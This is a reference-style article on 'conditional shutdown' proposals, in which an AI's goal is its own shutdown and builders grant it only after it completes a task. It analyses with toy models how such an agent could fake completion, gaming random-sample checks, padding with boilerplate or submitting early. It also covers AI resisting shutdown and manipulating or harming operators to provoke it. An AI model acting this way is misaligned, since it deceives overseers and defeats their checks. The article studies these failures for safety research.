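# Making an AI's shutdown conditional on finishing a task, and the incentive to fake completion

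## The idea of shutdown as payment for work

Conditional shutdown is a proposed design for AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Its builders would make shutdown the system's only goal and allow it to shut down only after it had finished a job for them. A system that wants to be shut down has no reason to resist it, which is why an idea that otherwise looks perverse appeals to researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm). The design is still theoretical, and the academic papers that develop it contain arguments and mathematical proofs but no experiments on such a system.

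### Goals, subgoals and the off-switch

Here, an *agent* is a system that chooses actions for the sake of some outcome. A *final goal* is something the agent wants for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is something it pursues only as a means. For someone who takes the bus to the dentist, the bus ride is a subgoal, and the dentist visit probably is too. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand and doesn't imply that it has feelings. In the formal models, the agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and it takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability.

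Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a robot whose goal is to fetch the coffee. Even without a wish to survive, a robot intelligent enough to see that being switched off would stop it from delivering the coffee has a reason to disable the switch first. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time when nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off before it is done. Its overall chance of success is then 81%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, and if doing so has no downside, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will do it. Russell holds that the same is true of almost any definite objective, such as curing cancer or calculating digits of pi.

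This creates the *shutdown problem* of how to build an agent that lets people switch it off and still does useful work the rest of the time. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They point out that it arises once an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the way to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. It does not arise for simple programs, which anyone can stop by pressing a button.

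Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the coffee argument is less general than it looks, because an agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's preferences, can conflict with self-preservation. The conclusion that an agent will resist shutdown requires further assumptions about which goals it has and how much weight each carries. Thorstad finds these assumptions undefended, especially in the most important cases, where the agent's actions would end in catastrophe.

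### Making shutdown the goal

The coffee robot resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from getting what it wants. An agent that wants to be shut down doesn't have that reason to resist, but if it had access to its own off-switch, it would press it without doing any work. The proposal therefore adds a *barrier* that keeps the agent from shutting itself down, which the builders lift when the agent has completed a task. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call the barrier an unfriendly environment. In their main example, the shutdown button sits in a safe, and the agent gets access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. There are several ways to link shutdown to the work, but in all of them shutdown is the agent's final goal and the work is a subgoal.

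Goldstein and Robinson, who are philosophers, propose giving the agent the goal of shutting down instead of a useful goal, because useful goals such as human flourishing are hard to put into words and shutdown is easy to define. One could define it as the agent's use of computing power falling below some threshold. The goal also stays the same from job to job, so a system that manages a business and a system that writes code could share it. To instill the goal, they suggest reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system receives numerical rewards for what it does. The training environment would contain a shutdown button, and every press would earn a large reward. They acknowledge that the agent might learn to care about the button and not about the shutdown, which would give it reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it without being shut down.

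Goldstein and Robinson also claim that shutdown has an advantage over other modest-looking goals. An agent that wants there to be at least a thousand paperclips can never be perfectly certain of its count, so even after making them it always has some reason to check again or make more as insurance, and it goes on using up resources indefinitely. An agent that has shut down can do nothing further, so any excess would have to come beforehand. Readers of the paper's forum draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2023), quickly saw that an agent that wants to stay off might first disable anyone who could switch it on again. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people may well thwart an agent that tries this, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. That reply seems right for an agent roughly as capable as the people around it, but much weaker for one that is far more capable.

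The barrier can also serve as a warning system. If its builders design it so that a dangerous skill, such as hacking, would get the agent through it, then an agent that acquires the skill uses it to shut itself down, and its disappearance warns everybody else. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire and consider it perhaps the biggest advantage of the approach. One barrier can serve as both a tripwire and a payment for work, but a tripwire has to let a capable agent through, while payment works only as long as doing the task is the agent's only way past the barrier.

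### A translation job

Suppose a firm needs a 200-page German maintenance manual translated into English and gives the job to a *shutdown-seeking agent*, an agent whose final goal is its own shutdown.

The agent's goal is for its program to stop running. The barrier is that only a control program belonging to the firm has a command for stopping it. The task is to produce an English manual that a technician can rely on. The *completion check* determines whether the task counts as done. Here it has two stages. A script confirms that every German section has an English counterpart, and then a bilingual editor reads ten pages picked at random. The last part is the release, in which the control program stops the agent if the manual passes. If the manual fails, the file comes back and the agent has to keep running, which is the only penalty that matters to it.

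The agent translates because it cannot stop itself, the firm will stop it if the check passes, and the check will probably pass if the translation is good. All three conditions must hold. If the agent finds another way to end its process, it will do that instead, and if it has no confidence that the firm will stop it, the check gives it no reason to do anything.

The main difficulty is in the last step, because the agent's goal is to pass the check, not to have the manual translated. It could pass by translating the manual well, but it could also translate most of it, fill the dull stretches with plausible boilerplate under the right headings, and submit that. If it fakes twenty of the two hundred pages, the editor's ten random pages will miss all twenty about one time in three. It might also find out which pages the editor will open, or persuade the editor that a full reading is unnecessary.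 All of this is *faked completion*, which means getting the check to pass without doing the task, whether by a false report or by work aimed at the check. Human translators face the same temptation, but they want to keep their reputation and get the next commission, and some of them care about the manual. The agent is designed to have none of these motives, and it will have stopped running before any technician opens the manual. An agent whose final goal was a good manual would not cheat in this way, since bad pages would work against its goal, but it would have the coffee robot's reason to guard its off-switch.

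### Where the proposal came from

Soares and colleagues were the first to examine an agent that values its own shutdown too much, and they did so in order to reject it. In their model, the agent acts, its programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets value from its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and a fixed amount of value from shutting down if somebody does. Its incentives depend on the size of that fixed amount. Suppose the ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, the programmers press the button half the time, and the agent can give up 2 points' worth of work to either cut the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. (These numbers are illustrative; Soares and colleagues prove the general case.) If shutdown is worth less than 5.5, the agent does best to keep people away from the button. If it is worth more than 10.5, the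 agent does best to get them to press it. At exactly 10, neither move benefits the agent, however little work it has to give up.

Soares and colleagues thought it very dangerous to make shutdown too rewarding. An agent that cannot press its own shutdown button, but knows that people press it when the system misbehaves, has a reason to misbehave. They warned that it might do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to shut it down. They looked instead for an agent indifferent to the button, but reported that none of their proposals had yet met all the requirements. They also objected more generally to restraining an agent that already has bad incentives, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They were discussing penalties for deception, but the objection applies in much the same way to a barrier around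 an agent that wants to get past it.

A year later, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) took a more mathematical approach to the idea. It studies AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly general learning agent that no computer could actually run. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more input and takes no more actions, and shows that the agent values death exactly as it would value a reward of zero for ever after. For a version of the agent that knows how its environment works, death is the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best outcome, even though shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour. The paper tentatively suggests that a designer could use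 this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes competent enough, when it might otherwise have gone on improving itself towards superintelligence. It also acknowledges that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Because the agent has no task to finish, shutdown in this proposal is a tripwire rather than payment for work.

The popular version of the idea comes from Mr. Meeseeks, a character in the television series *Rick and Morty* who first appeared in a January 2014 episode. Pressing a button on a box summons a Meeseeks, which carries out one request and vanishes. Existing is painful to it, so it is keen to finish. In the episode, Jerry asks for help taking two strokes off his golf game but fails to improve. His Meeseeks summons another to help, which summons another, until the group decides that killing Jerry would take all the strokes off his game. Eric Zhang's forum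 post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) uses the character as a model for AI. Zhang's system would want above all to shut down, and secondarily to do its operator's task. It could shut itself down by solving a "tripwire problem", which would be hard enough that the system would ordinarily do the operator's task instead, but easy enough that it would solve the problem long before it became dangerous. Among the drawbacks Zhang listed were that the system might suffer, if it could feel anything, and that it might come to want its operators dead, as in the cartoon.

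One commenter raised an objection that applies to every version of the proposal. Anyone who could reliably instil a wish for shutdown could presumably use the same tools to make the system care about the task, and would then not need a bargain. Zhang replied that immediate shutdown, with no successor systems and no elaborate schemes, may be an unusually easy goal to instil, but added that this intuition needed more thought. If a wish for shutdown is no easier to produce than a wish for good translations, the barrier and the check are unnecessary.

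Goldstein and Robinson's draft followed on 31 May 2023, twelve days after Zhang's post, by the dates on GreaterWrong's *Tripwire* page, an index of forum posts. Readers disputed how new it was, and several recalled earlier discussions, but nobody gave a reference when Goldstein and Robinson asked for one. The more useful criticism was that for most tasks worth giving to a very capable AI, angering people into shutting it down would be easier than doing the work. The 2024 version in the journal *Philosophical Studies* discusses this at more length than the draft. It gives the example of a system that is supposed to draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures in the hope that someone will turn it off. The suggested remedy is a slow shutdown, in which the builders cut the system's computing power until it can do almost nothing but has not quite stopped, so that misbehaving becomes a worse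 route to shutdown than drawing the animals. The journal version adds that the agent might be allowed to shut down without cracking the safe once it has achieved enough of what people want from it.

In a March 2026 paper, Conitzer credits the 2016 and 2024 papers and presents the shutdown goal mainly as a failsafe to add to other safety methods. He describes two forms. In one, shutdown is the agent's primary goal and the useful work is its fallback. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and the builders promise to shut it down if it does "a reasonable job" at something else. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (August 2026) proposed the promise version again and called it "Meeseeks alignment", a name that a reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft had suggested three years earlier. The post also proposes testing whether the machine has acquired the goal by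 giving it the opportunity to shut itself down and seeing whether it does.

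## The ways a task can be tied to shutdown

The proposals differ in whether shutdown is the agent's only goal and in who shuts it down after people accept its work. Both differences affect what the agent can gain by cheating.

### Exchange: access to the button for finished work

In an *exchange*, shutdown is the agent's only final goal, the agent can press the shutdown button itself, and finishing its work gives it access to the button. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, the button is in a safe, which the agent can also open by cracking its cryptographic codes. The agent therefore has to work only if it can't crack the codes.

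All of this depends on which route to shutdown is easiest. Goldstein and Robinson want the task to be the easiest route, so that an agent would have to become much more capable to take any other. Slime Mold Time Mold adds harming the people in charge as a route, and says the task should be easier than self-destruction, which should be easier than killing the operators.

If the task turns out to be impossible, the agent moves on to the next easiest route to shutdown. If that is taking the codes from the safe, the task goes undone but nobody gets hurt. If the codes are also out of reach, the only remaining obstacle is the people who control the safe. The Meeseeks that couldn't improve Jerry's golf were in roughly this position. This danger is why a builder doesn't want a perfect safe, but making the safe easier to open also makes the agent more likely to skip the task.

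The wording of the goal also affects whether the agent has a reason to work. A footnote in Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft suggests the conditional goal "shut down if you can", which they interpret as "either don't develop the dangerous capability, or shut down". An agent with this goal has no reason to acquire the capability, because without it the goal is already met. It also has no reason to work for access to the safe, because while the safe is closed it can't shut down, and the goal is met then too. The conditional goal could serve for a tripwire, but using shutdown as a reward for work requires an agent that wants shutdown even when it can't have it.

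### Promise: people do the switching off

In a *promise*, the agent again wants only shutdown, but it has no button to reach. In Conitzer's example, the builders tell the agent that they will shut it down if it does its job reasonably well. The translation job also works this way, since the firm's control program stops the agent. Goldstein and Robinson suggest another version, in which each user could hold a unique shutdown command and would therefore judge whether the task is complete.

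The agent can then be shut down only if somebody decides to do it, or if a program that somebody wrote does it. The agent has to believe that people will keep their word once they have the work, whereas an agent with access to the button only has to believe that the button works. A standard like "reasonable" also allows partial success. If ten pages of the German manual are illegible, the agent can translate the other 190 and hope that this is enough. If nothing it can do would be enough, there is no safe for it to crack, and it can only try whatever else might make people switch it off.

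A commenter under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* asked whether such an agent would bully its operators into shutting it down right away. The reply was that only an agent aware of its own situation could do this, and that detecting such awareness was part of the point. That may be a fair answer for a tripwire, but it doesn't help when shutdown is promised in return for finishing a task, because any agent that understands its situation well enough to work for the promise also knows whom to bully.

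In both the exchange and the promise, the task is only a means to being shut down. If a power cut permanently stops the translation agent halfway through the manual, nothing has gone wrong by its own standards, because it wanted to stop. It has no preference between a good translation and plausible boilerplate if both would pass the check equally fast and with equal probability, and it prefers the boilerplate if that is faster or more likely to pass.

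### Ranked goals: shutdown first, the task second

With *ranked goals*, the agent wants above all to be shut down, but it also has the task as a separate, lower goal. In Conitzer's version, the task is a fallback in case shutdown fails. The agent is placed inside two nested sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), with a simple, reliable shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that an agent with any worrying skill could escape it and reach the button. An agent without such skills pursues its next goal, being helpful through a restricted channel such as text messages.

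In this design, a barrier keeps the agent from shutting itself down, and nobody lifts it when the task is done. The agent seeks shutdown, but its shutdown isn't conditional on the task, so there is no completion check for it to fool. If the task is impossible, the agent does as much of it as it can and keeps running until people stop it or it gets past the barrier. Because the shutdown goal is only a failsafe, builders can still make the secondary objective as safe as they know how. But they have to give the agent a useful goal, which is the difficult step that Goldstein and Robinson wanted to avoid.

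Zhang wrote of his own agent that it "intrinsically wants to do the task, it just wants to shut down more", and conceded that this could lead to problems with successor agents. In Conitzer's version, the secondary objective counts only if shutdown fails, so an agent that can reach the button gains nothing by working first. Zhang's agent values both the task and shutdown, so it can finish the task and then press the button, as long as it is confident that the button will still be there. Conitzer fears that his own version could also delay shutdown if earlier training has taught the system to complete every objective it receives. Such a system might put off its shutdown and make major changes in the world to do the secondary task as well as possible.

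Conitzer also worries that the agent will spend all its time looking for a way out. He thinks builders can design the situation so that the agent's best choice, after a short attempt, is to give up and work. The ways out should be puzzles that the agent will solve either immediately or never. The length of the search also depends on how much more the agent values shutdown than the task. Suppose that shutdown is worth 1,000 to the agent, and a good manual is worth 10 and takes 100 hours. An hour of translating then adds 0.1, so an hour spent on escape is the better use of time if it raises the chance of shutdown by more than one in ten thousand. Making shutdown less valuable would shorten the search, but if its value falls below that of the manual, the agent has the same reason as the coffee robot to guard the switch.

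With these numbers, a real interest in the task prevents faking only when faking would raise the chance of shutdown by less than one percentage point. Suppose the builders combine ranked goals with a promise, and shut the agent down once the manual passes a check. An honest translation has a 97% chance of passing, so it is worth 970 plus 10 for the manual, or 980. Boilerplate written to pass the check succeeds 99% of the time and is worth 990, so the agent fakes. If the boilerplate passed only 97.5% of the time, it would be worth 975, and the agent would translate.

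### Slow shutdown, and happy and sad shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson treat the objection that the agent will manipulate people as a problem of building the barrier correctly, and they propose slow shutdown as a way to correct it. When the system misbehaves, its operators cut its computing power until it is almost shut down, instead of switching it off. This leaves it too little computing power to keep manipulating people or do anything else that would hasten its full shutdown.

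Suppose honest work would get the agent shut down in ten days, and frightening its operators would get it shut down in one. If the operators instead respond to being frightened by running the agent on very little computing power for thirty days before shutting it down, honest work is faster. This deters only an agent that cares when it is shut down. An agent that cares only about being shut down eventually has no reason to avoid the delay. The reduced computing power also must not count as shutdown under the agent's goal. If the goal is for computing power to fall below a threshold, the operators have to stay above the threshold while going low enough to make the agent harmless.

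A slow shutdown seems easy to carry out when the agent has only produced a disturbing picture. It is much harder when the agent is doing serious damage, because the operators will want to turn it off immediately, and the agent may foresee this. A commenter on the 2023 draft pointed out that large harms make shutdown more likely than small ones, so the agent has a reason to go straight to the large ones. Another reader wanted people to commit instead to shutting the system down at once whenever it makes a plausible threat. The agent would then have no reason to carry out its threats, but making one would be the quickest way to get shut down, so no work would get done.

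The 2023 draft contains another remedy, which the journal version leaves out. The builders would create two buttons, one for a "happy shutdown" and one for a "sad shutdown", and give the agent the goal of reaching the happy one and avoiding the sad one. They could then threaten a manipulative agent with the sad button. Goldstein and Robinson thought this might deter agents from refusing orders or hurting people to get themselves shut down.

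Whether this design would work depends on how the agent values a sad shutdown compared with continuing to run. Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 10 to the agent and running indefinitely is worth 0. If a sad shutdown is worth −5, the threat is effective, but the agent has a reason to disable the sad button, so the shutdown problem returns for the button people would use in an emergency. If a sad shutdown is worth 5, the agent has no reason to resist it. But a task with a 40% chance of success is then worth only 4, so the agent does better to provoke its operators into pressing the sad button. The agent must also care about how it is shut down, and that goal is harder to define than simply being off.

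### Shutdown as a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, developers can put the goal of shutting down into the reward function in two main ways. They can reward the agent when it shuts down, as Goldstein and Robinson propose, or penalize it for every step it keeps running. Goldstein and Robinson mention the penalty as a way to build the goal deeper into the training. They concede that training for shutdown may accidentally produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible.

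The penalty goes back to the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses the same method. Martin and colleagues' proof that such an agent seeks death assumes that it has an action certain to stop it immediately. An agent behind a barrier has no such action, and it chooses whichever plan has the smallest total penalty.

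Slime Mold Time Mold suggests a milder form, where the machine loses points for every second it is active but can put itself to sleep. Some existing programs behave a little like this. The post's examples include a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing and a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. Slime Mold Time Mold considers the sleep version less safe because somebody could wake the agent.

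Which form makes the agent impatient depends on *discounting*, the common practice of shrinking a reward by a fixed proportion for each step the agent waits for it. The table shows how much four plans are worth to an agent that receives either a reward of 1 at shutdown or a penalty of 1 per step, with no discount and with a discount of 1% per step.

| Agent stops after | Reward at shutdown, no discount | Reward at shutdown, 1% discount | Penalty per step, no discount | Penalty per step, 1% discount |
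|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 | 0.90 | −10 | −9.6 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.37 | −100 | −63.4 |
| 200 steps | 1 | 0.13 | −200 | −86.6 |
| never | 0 | 0 | unlimited loss | −100 |

A penalty for every step gives the agent a reason to shut down sooner, with or without a discount. A reward at shutdown does so only if there is a discount, because otherwise the agent is indifferent between stopping after 10 steps and after 200. With a discount, the two forms rank all plans identically, because each plan's total penalty is 100 times its reward, minus 100.

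Conitzer wants a powerful agent to go straight to the button without rearranging the world first, and impatience helps with this. An agent that only wants to stop eventually could take a very long time to do so. The 2024 paper's definition of not resisting shutdown would allow this, because an agent can satisfy it while resisting temporarily, as long as it shuts down later. But an impatient agent has a reason to skimp on proofreading, since every hour of it delays shutdown. Discounting also inclines the agent to gamble, for example by making a quick, risky submission. In the table's terms, an even chance of stopping now or after 200 steps is worth 0.57, while stopping after exactly 100 steps is worth 0.37.

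*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the opposite failure. It considers an agent whose end goal is shutdown. If the agent treats steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, rather than only as means, it may stay on indefinitely to collect more of that reward. In conditional shutdown, the task is such a step, so a builder who rewards the translation agent for each chapter could end up with an agent that never delivers the last one.

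### The alternative: an agent that doesn't care

*Utility indifference*, the main rival to all of these designs, aims for an agent that does its ordinary work and has no preference about whether anybody presses the button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a person ready to blow it up at the slightest sign of defection. The detonator alone doesn't help, because a clever enough AI will first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

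Soares and colleagues worked this out for an agent that chooses an action *a* before people decide about the button. Let U_N be the value the agent places on its ordinary work, and U_S the value it places on shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E stands for the average value the agent expects. The correction adds what the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so the agent expects the same value either way. If ordinary work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 3, the correction is 7. If the agent then wins the lottery and ordinary work becomes worth 1,000, the correction rises to 997. A correction fixed at 7 would have given the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove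 that their agent won't give up any value, however small, to change the chance of a press.

They also found two serious faults. The first is that an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site won't spend even a minute making the machines obey the shutdown button, because the correction cancels whatever it would lose by leaving them running. The second is that the agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, so it can improve its prospects by having the button pressed when things go badly. In their example, a coin toss will bring the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails, so on average it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values its situation at 10 and builds the arm. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proves that indifference can keep an agent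 responsive to shutdown instructions under certain assumptions, including that the human remains vigilant. It confirms that such an agent doesn't prepare for an instruction to shut down and may build subagents that won't obey one.

Goldstein and Robinson say the main advantage of indifference is that it avoids manipulation, though they don't consider manipulation a very serious worry. They say the main advantage of pure shutdown-seeking is that it is easier to train, because a builder can reward shutdown directly, whereas indifference requires a precise balance between the ordinary goals and the shutdown goal.

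They concede too much to indifference. Soares and colleagues warn that an indifferent agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people press it. Indifference removes the agent's constant wish to be switched off, but not its wish to be switched off after bad news. The claim about training is plausible, but neither paper tests it. It also covers only part of the job, because a builder who wants useful work from a shutdown-seeking agent must make the safe neither too strong nor too weak, and the agent impatient enough for a slow shutdown to deter it. The precision that indifference requires inside the agent is instead required in its surroundings, where people can at least inspect it.

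Whether a shutdown-seeking agent counts as a solution depends on how the problem is defined. Thorstad cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who requires that an agent try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button. A shutdown-seeking agent fails that test by design. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His reason doesn't cover an agent that seeks shutdown only to avoid an ordinary task, such as a translation job.

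Goldstein and Robinson also admit that their agent may resist having its shutdown goal removed, since it would then be less likely to shut down. They accept this because people could still switch it off. They say that subagents are a problem for both approaches. An agent that has to produce paperclips before it can shut down might build specialised helpers that don't want to shut down themselves. They expect it to build safe helpers, because it would face the same risks as human designers and would worry about helpers with the wrong goals. The comparison is weak because human designers have to live with what they build, whereas a helper that goes wrong after the agent has shut down does the agent no harm.

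## When honest work is the quickest way to shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson want the easiest path to shutdown to be "simply doing what we ask". If the agent wants to stop soon, the easiest path is the quickest one, so a builder has to compare how long honest work takes with how long faking it takes, including failed attempts. The small model below is this reference's own illustration of that comparison, and its numbers are invented.

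### The expected time to shutdown

The agent in the model wants to minimize the average number of hours until its shutdown. It makes an attempt that takes *t* hours and submits it to the completion check, which accepts it with probability *p*. If the check accepts the attempt, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it has to run for another *D* hours, the *rejection delay*, before it can try again. Each attempt starts from nothing, and earlier rejections don't change its chance of passing. For a fake attempt, *p* is the *false-pass rate*.

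Call the average time to shutdown E. The agent always spends *t* hours on its first attempt. With probability 1 − p it then loses D hours as well and is back where it started, with E hours still to go on average:

E = t + (1 − p)(D + E)

Solving for E gives

E = (t + (1 − p)D) / p

An agent whose attempts pass a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, three of which fail and lead to a delay.

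Neuroscientists who study quick decisions use the reciprocal of this expression. An animal or a person earns a reward for each right answer and waits through a penalty period after each wrong one. *A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* gives the standard measure of performance, reward per second, as the chance of a right answer divided by the average length of a trial, including penalties. An agent that minimises its expected time to shutdown therefore faces the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as a subject that maximises its reward per second.

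### How long the rejection delay has to be

Suppose honest work takes 100 hours and passes 95% of the time, while a fake takes 2 hours and passes 5% of the time. If the agent can resubmit without penalty after a rejection, it needs about 105 hours on average to pass by working honestly and 40 hours to pass by faking, since it needs an average of twenty fakes. Faking is therefore the quicker way to shutdown, even though the check catches 19 fakes out of 20.

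A short delay changes the result, because the faker suffers it 19 times on average and the honest worker hardly ever. Setting the two expected times equal gives the break-even delay. If honest work takes t_h hours and passes with probability p_h, and a fake takes t_f hours and passes with probability p_f, then

break-even D = (p_f × t_h − p_h × t_f) / (p_h − p_f)

With the numbers above, this is about 3.4 hours. It rises steeply as the check gets worse.

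| False-pass rate | Break-even delay | Average time for honest work at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none needed | 105 hours |
| 5% | 3.4 hours | 105 hours |
| 20% | 24 hours | 107 hours |
| 50% | 107 hours | 111 hours |
| 80% | 521 hours | 133 hours |
| 90% | 1,762 hours | 198 hours |
| 95% or more | no delay is long enough | – |

If one trick always passes, the agent finishes in two hours and never faces the delay, so lengthening the delay doesn't help. It also doesn't help against any other quick fake that passes at least as often as honest work.

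Wrongly rejecting good work also weakens the deterrent. If honest work passes only 60% of the time and half of all fakes still pass, the break-even delay rises from 107 hours to 488, and an honest agent needs 492 hours on average to get a 100-hour job accepted. Longer jobs also need longer delays. A 1,000-hour task with a 5% false-pass rate and a two-hour fake needs a delay of about 53 hours.

A slow check can replace a formal penalty. A check that takes four hours whether the work passes or fails deters faking as well as a four-hour delay after rejection, which is enough in the first example. However, honest work also has to wait four hours. Either way, the delay deters the agent only if it counts waiting as time spent running. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests a machine that can put itself to sleep, and such a machine could sleep through the delay and lose nothing.

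Builders could in principle find the right delay by trial and error, but they would learn only of the fakes that the check catches. Goldstein and Robinson defend shutdown-seeking on the ground that it fails safely, so people can adjust the agent's environment and start again. That works for their example of an agent that draws disturbing pictures, because people can see the pictures. But a fake that passes the check looks like a success. The worse the check is, the fewer warnings builders get for each fake that passes. With a false-pass rate of 5%, they see 19 rejections for every fake that gets through. At 50% they see one, and if a trick always works they see none.

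### Why the agent hands work in early

An agent can also cheat by working on the real task but stopping too soon. Suppose its chance of passing after *t* hours of work is 1 − e^(−t/20). The chance is 63% after 20 hours, 86% after 40 and 99.3% after 100, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

If rejection carries no penalty, the agent's best plan is to keep submitting tiny attempts until one passes. A one-minute attempt has less than one chance in a thousand of passing, but twenty hours of such attempts have the same 63% chance as a single twenty-hour attempt, and the agent can stop as soon as one passes, which takes 20 hours on average. A manual that passes after one minute's work is unfinished and has passed only because of a gap in the check.

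A delay makes the agent work longer before it submits.

| Rejection delay | Hours of work before submitting | Chance of passing | Average time to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as few as possible | close to 0 | 20 hours |
| 10 hours | 17 | 58% | 37 hours |
| 50 hours | 33 | 81% | 53 hours |
| 200 hours | 52 | 93% | 72 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 80 | 98% | 100 hours |

The agent keeps working as long as another hour of work cuts the expected time lost to rejection by more than an hour. With a 50-hour delay, the chance of rejection after 33 hours of work is about 19%, and one more hour would cut it by about one percentage point. A rejection adds the 50-hour delay plus another 53 hours to reach shutdown, so the extra hour saves almost exactly one hour, and the agent submits. Raising the delay from 50 hours to 200 makes the agent work 19 hours longer, and raising it to 1,000 adds only 28 more.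 A builder who needs 99.9% reliability would have to set a delay of nearly 20,000 hours.

Rats respond to a delay in the same direction. Reinagel (2013), in *Speed and accuracy of visual image discrimination by rats*, trained twelve rats to choose between two pictures for water, with no time limit. A wrong choice meant a wait before the next trial. When Reinagel lengthened the wait from 2 seconds to 6 for two of the rats, both became more accurate and slower, with median reaction times rising from 0.72 to 0.79 seconds and from 0.99 to 1.10 seconds. Tripling the wait increased reaction times by only about a tenth, which fits the model's diminishing returns, although two rats are not much evidence and rats do not minimise expected time as the model assumes.

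### Where the impatience comes from

The agent rushes only because it wants to stop soon. If it cares only about being shut down eventually and has one chance to submit, it chooses the method more likely to pass. When honest work passes 95% of the time, for example, it fakes if the best fake passes 96% of the time but works honestly if the best fake passes 94%. If it can try as often as it likes, it is certain to pass eventually with either method, so it has no reason to prefer one.

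An agent that has one submission and doesn't care about time would never submit under the pass curve above, because another hour of work always raises its chance of passing a little. That chance is 99.3% after 100 hours and 99.995% after 200. Its builder would have to set a deadline.

Conitzer wants a powerful agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly" for the sake of safety. That is sensible when the agent can already reach the button. In a conditional shutdown, though, the same wish for speed also applies to the hours the agent is supposed to spend translating the manual before it can reach the button.

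A builder could try making speed count only once the barrier is open. The agent would then press the button promptly and have no reason to hurry the work, but it would also have no reason to finish it, so it would need the deadline again. Conitzer also proposes making the button very simple and fast, which provides some of the speed without requiring an impatient agent. He warns that putting grace and speed into the objective runs into the usual difficulty of specifying anything precisely to an AI.

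An ongoing penalty, such as the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, can also make an agent impatient. If shutdown is the agent's only goal, making the penalty smaller doesn't help. A penalty of 0.001 per hour leads to the same choice as a penalty of 1 per hour, because both rank the agent's plans in the same order. The size matters only if the agent also has other goals.

A similar rush to finish already occurs in ordinary machine learning. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents that learn by copying an expert, while a second program scores how closely their behaviour resembles the expert's. If the scores are always negative, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can, which the paper calls termination bias. This can be useful when the builder wants a task done quickly, but an episode may end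 in several ways, only some of which complete the task. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the final state. The paper objects that if much of the reward comes from being in that state, the agent may not distinguish the expert's route from other routes that also end the episode. An agent rewarded for shutdown has the same problem, because being off is the same state however the agent reached it.

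Discounting makes the agent harder to deter than a running cost alone. Suppose shutdown loses 1% of its value for every hour the agent waits. The break-even delay in the first example then rises from 3.4 hours to about 7.7. At 5% per hour, no delay deters faking. Shutdown after a hundred hours of honest work is worth only 0.006 of an immediate shutdown, while a single two-hour fake with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.045, even if rejection meant the agent would run forever. With these numbers, the delay stops working once the discount passes about 3% per hour. A rejection delay therefore works only if the agent is impatient enough for the delay to matter, but not so impatient that it prefers faking regardless.

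### When a rejection teaches the agent something

The assumption that every attempt is a fresh start is convenient and mostly false. A translator whose manual comes back doesn't throw it away.

In the translation job, twenty faked pages get past the editor's ten-page sample about one time in three, and faking them saves ten hours out of 100. If the agent had to start over after every rejection, faking would be much slower than honest work. Each 90-hour attempt would pass about 32% of the time (allowing for the 5% of honest work that also fails), so the job would take 279 hours on average, even with no delays. But if the agent can resubmit the same file and the editor picks ten new pages, it works the 90 hours only once. Faking is then faster than honest work unless each rejection adds at least about five hours. The firm could prevent this by having the editor read the whole manual after a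 rejection.

The agent may also learn what the check looks for. Suppose the two-hour fake passes 5% of the time at first, and each rejection teaches the agent enough to raise that chance by five percentage points. It then needs about five attempts on average instead of 20, and the break-even delay rises from 3.4 hours to about 22. A short explanation of why the work failed is useful to an honest agent, but it also helps a dishonest one improve its fake.

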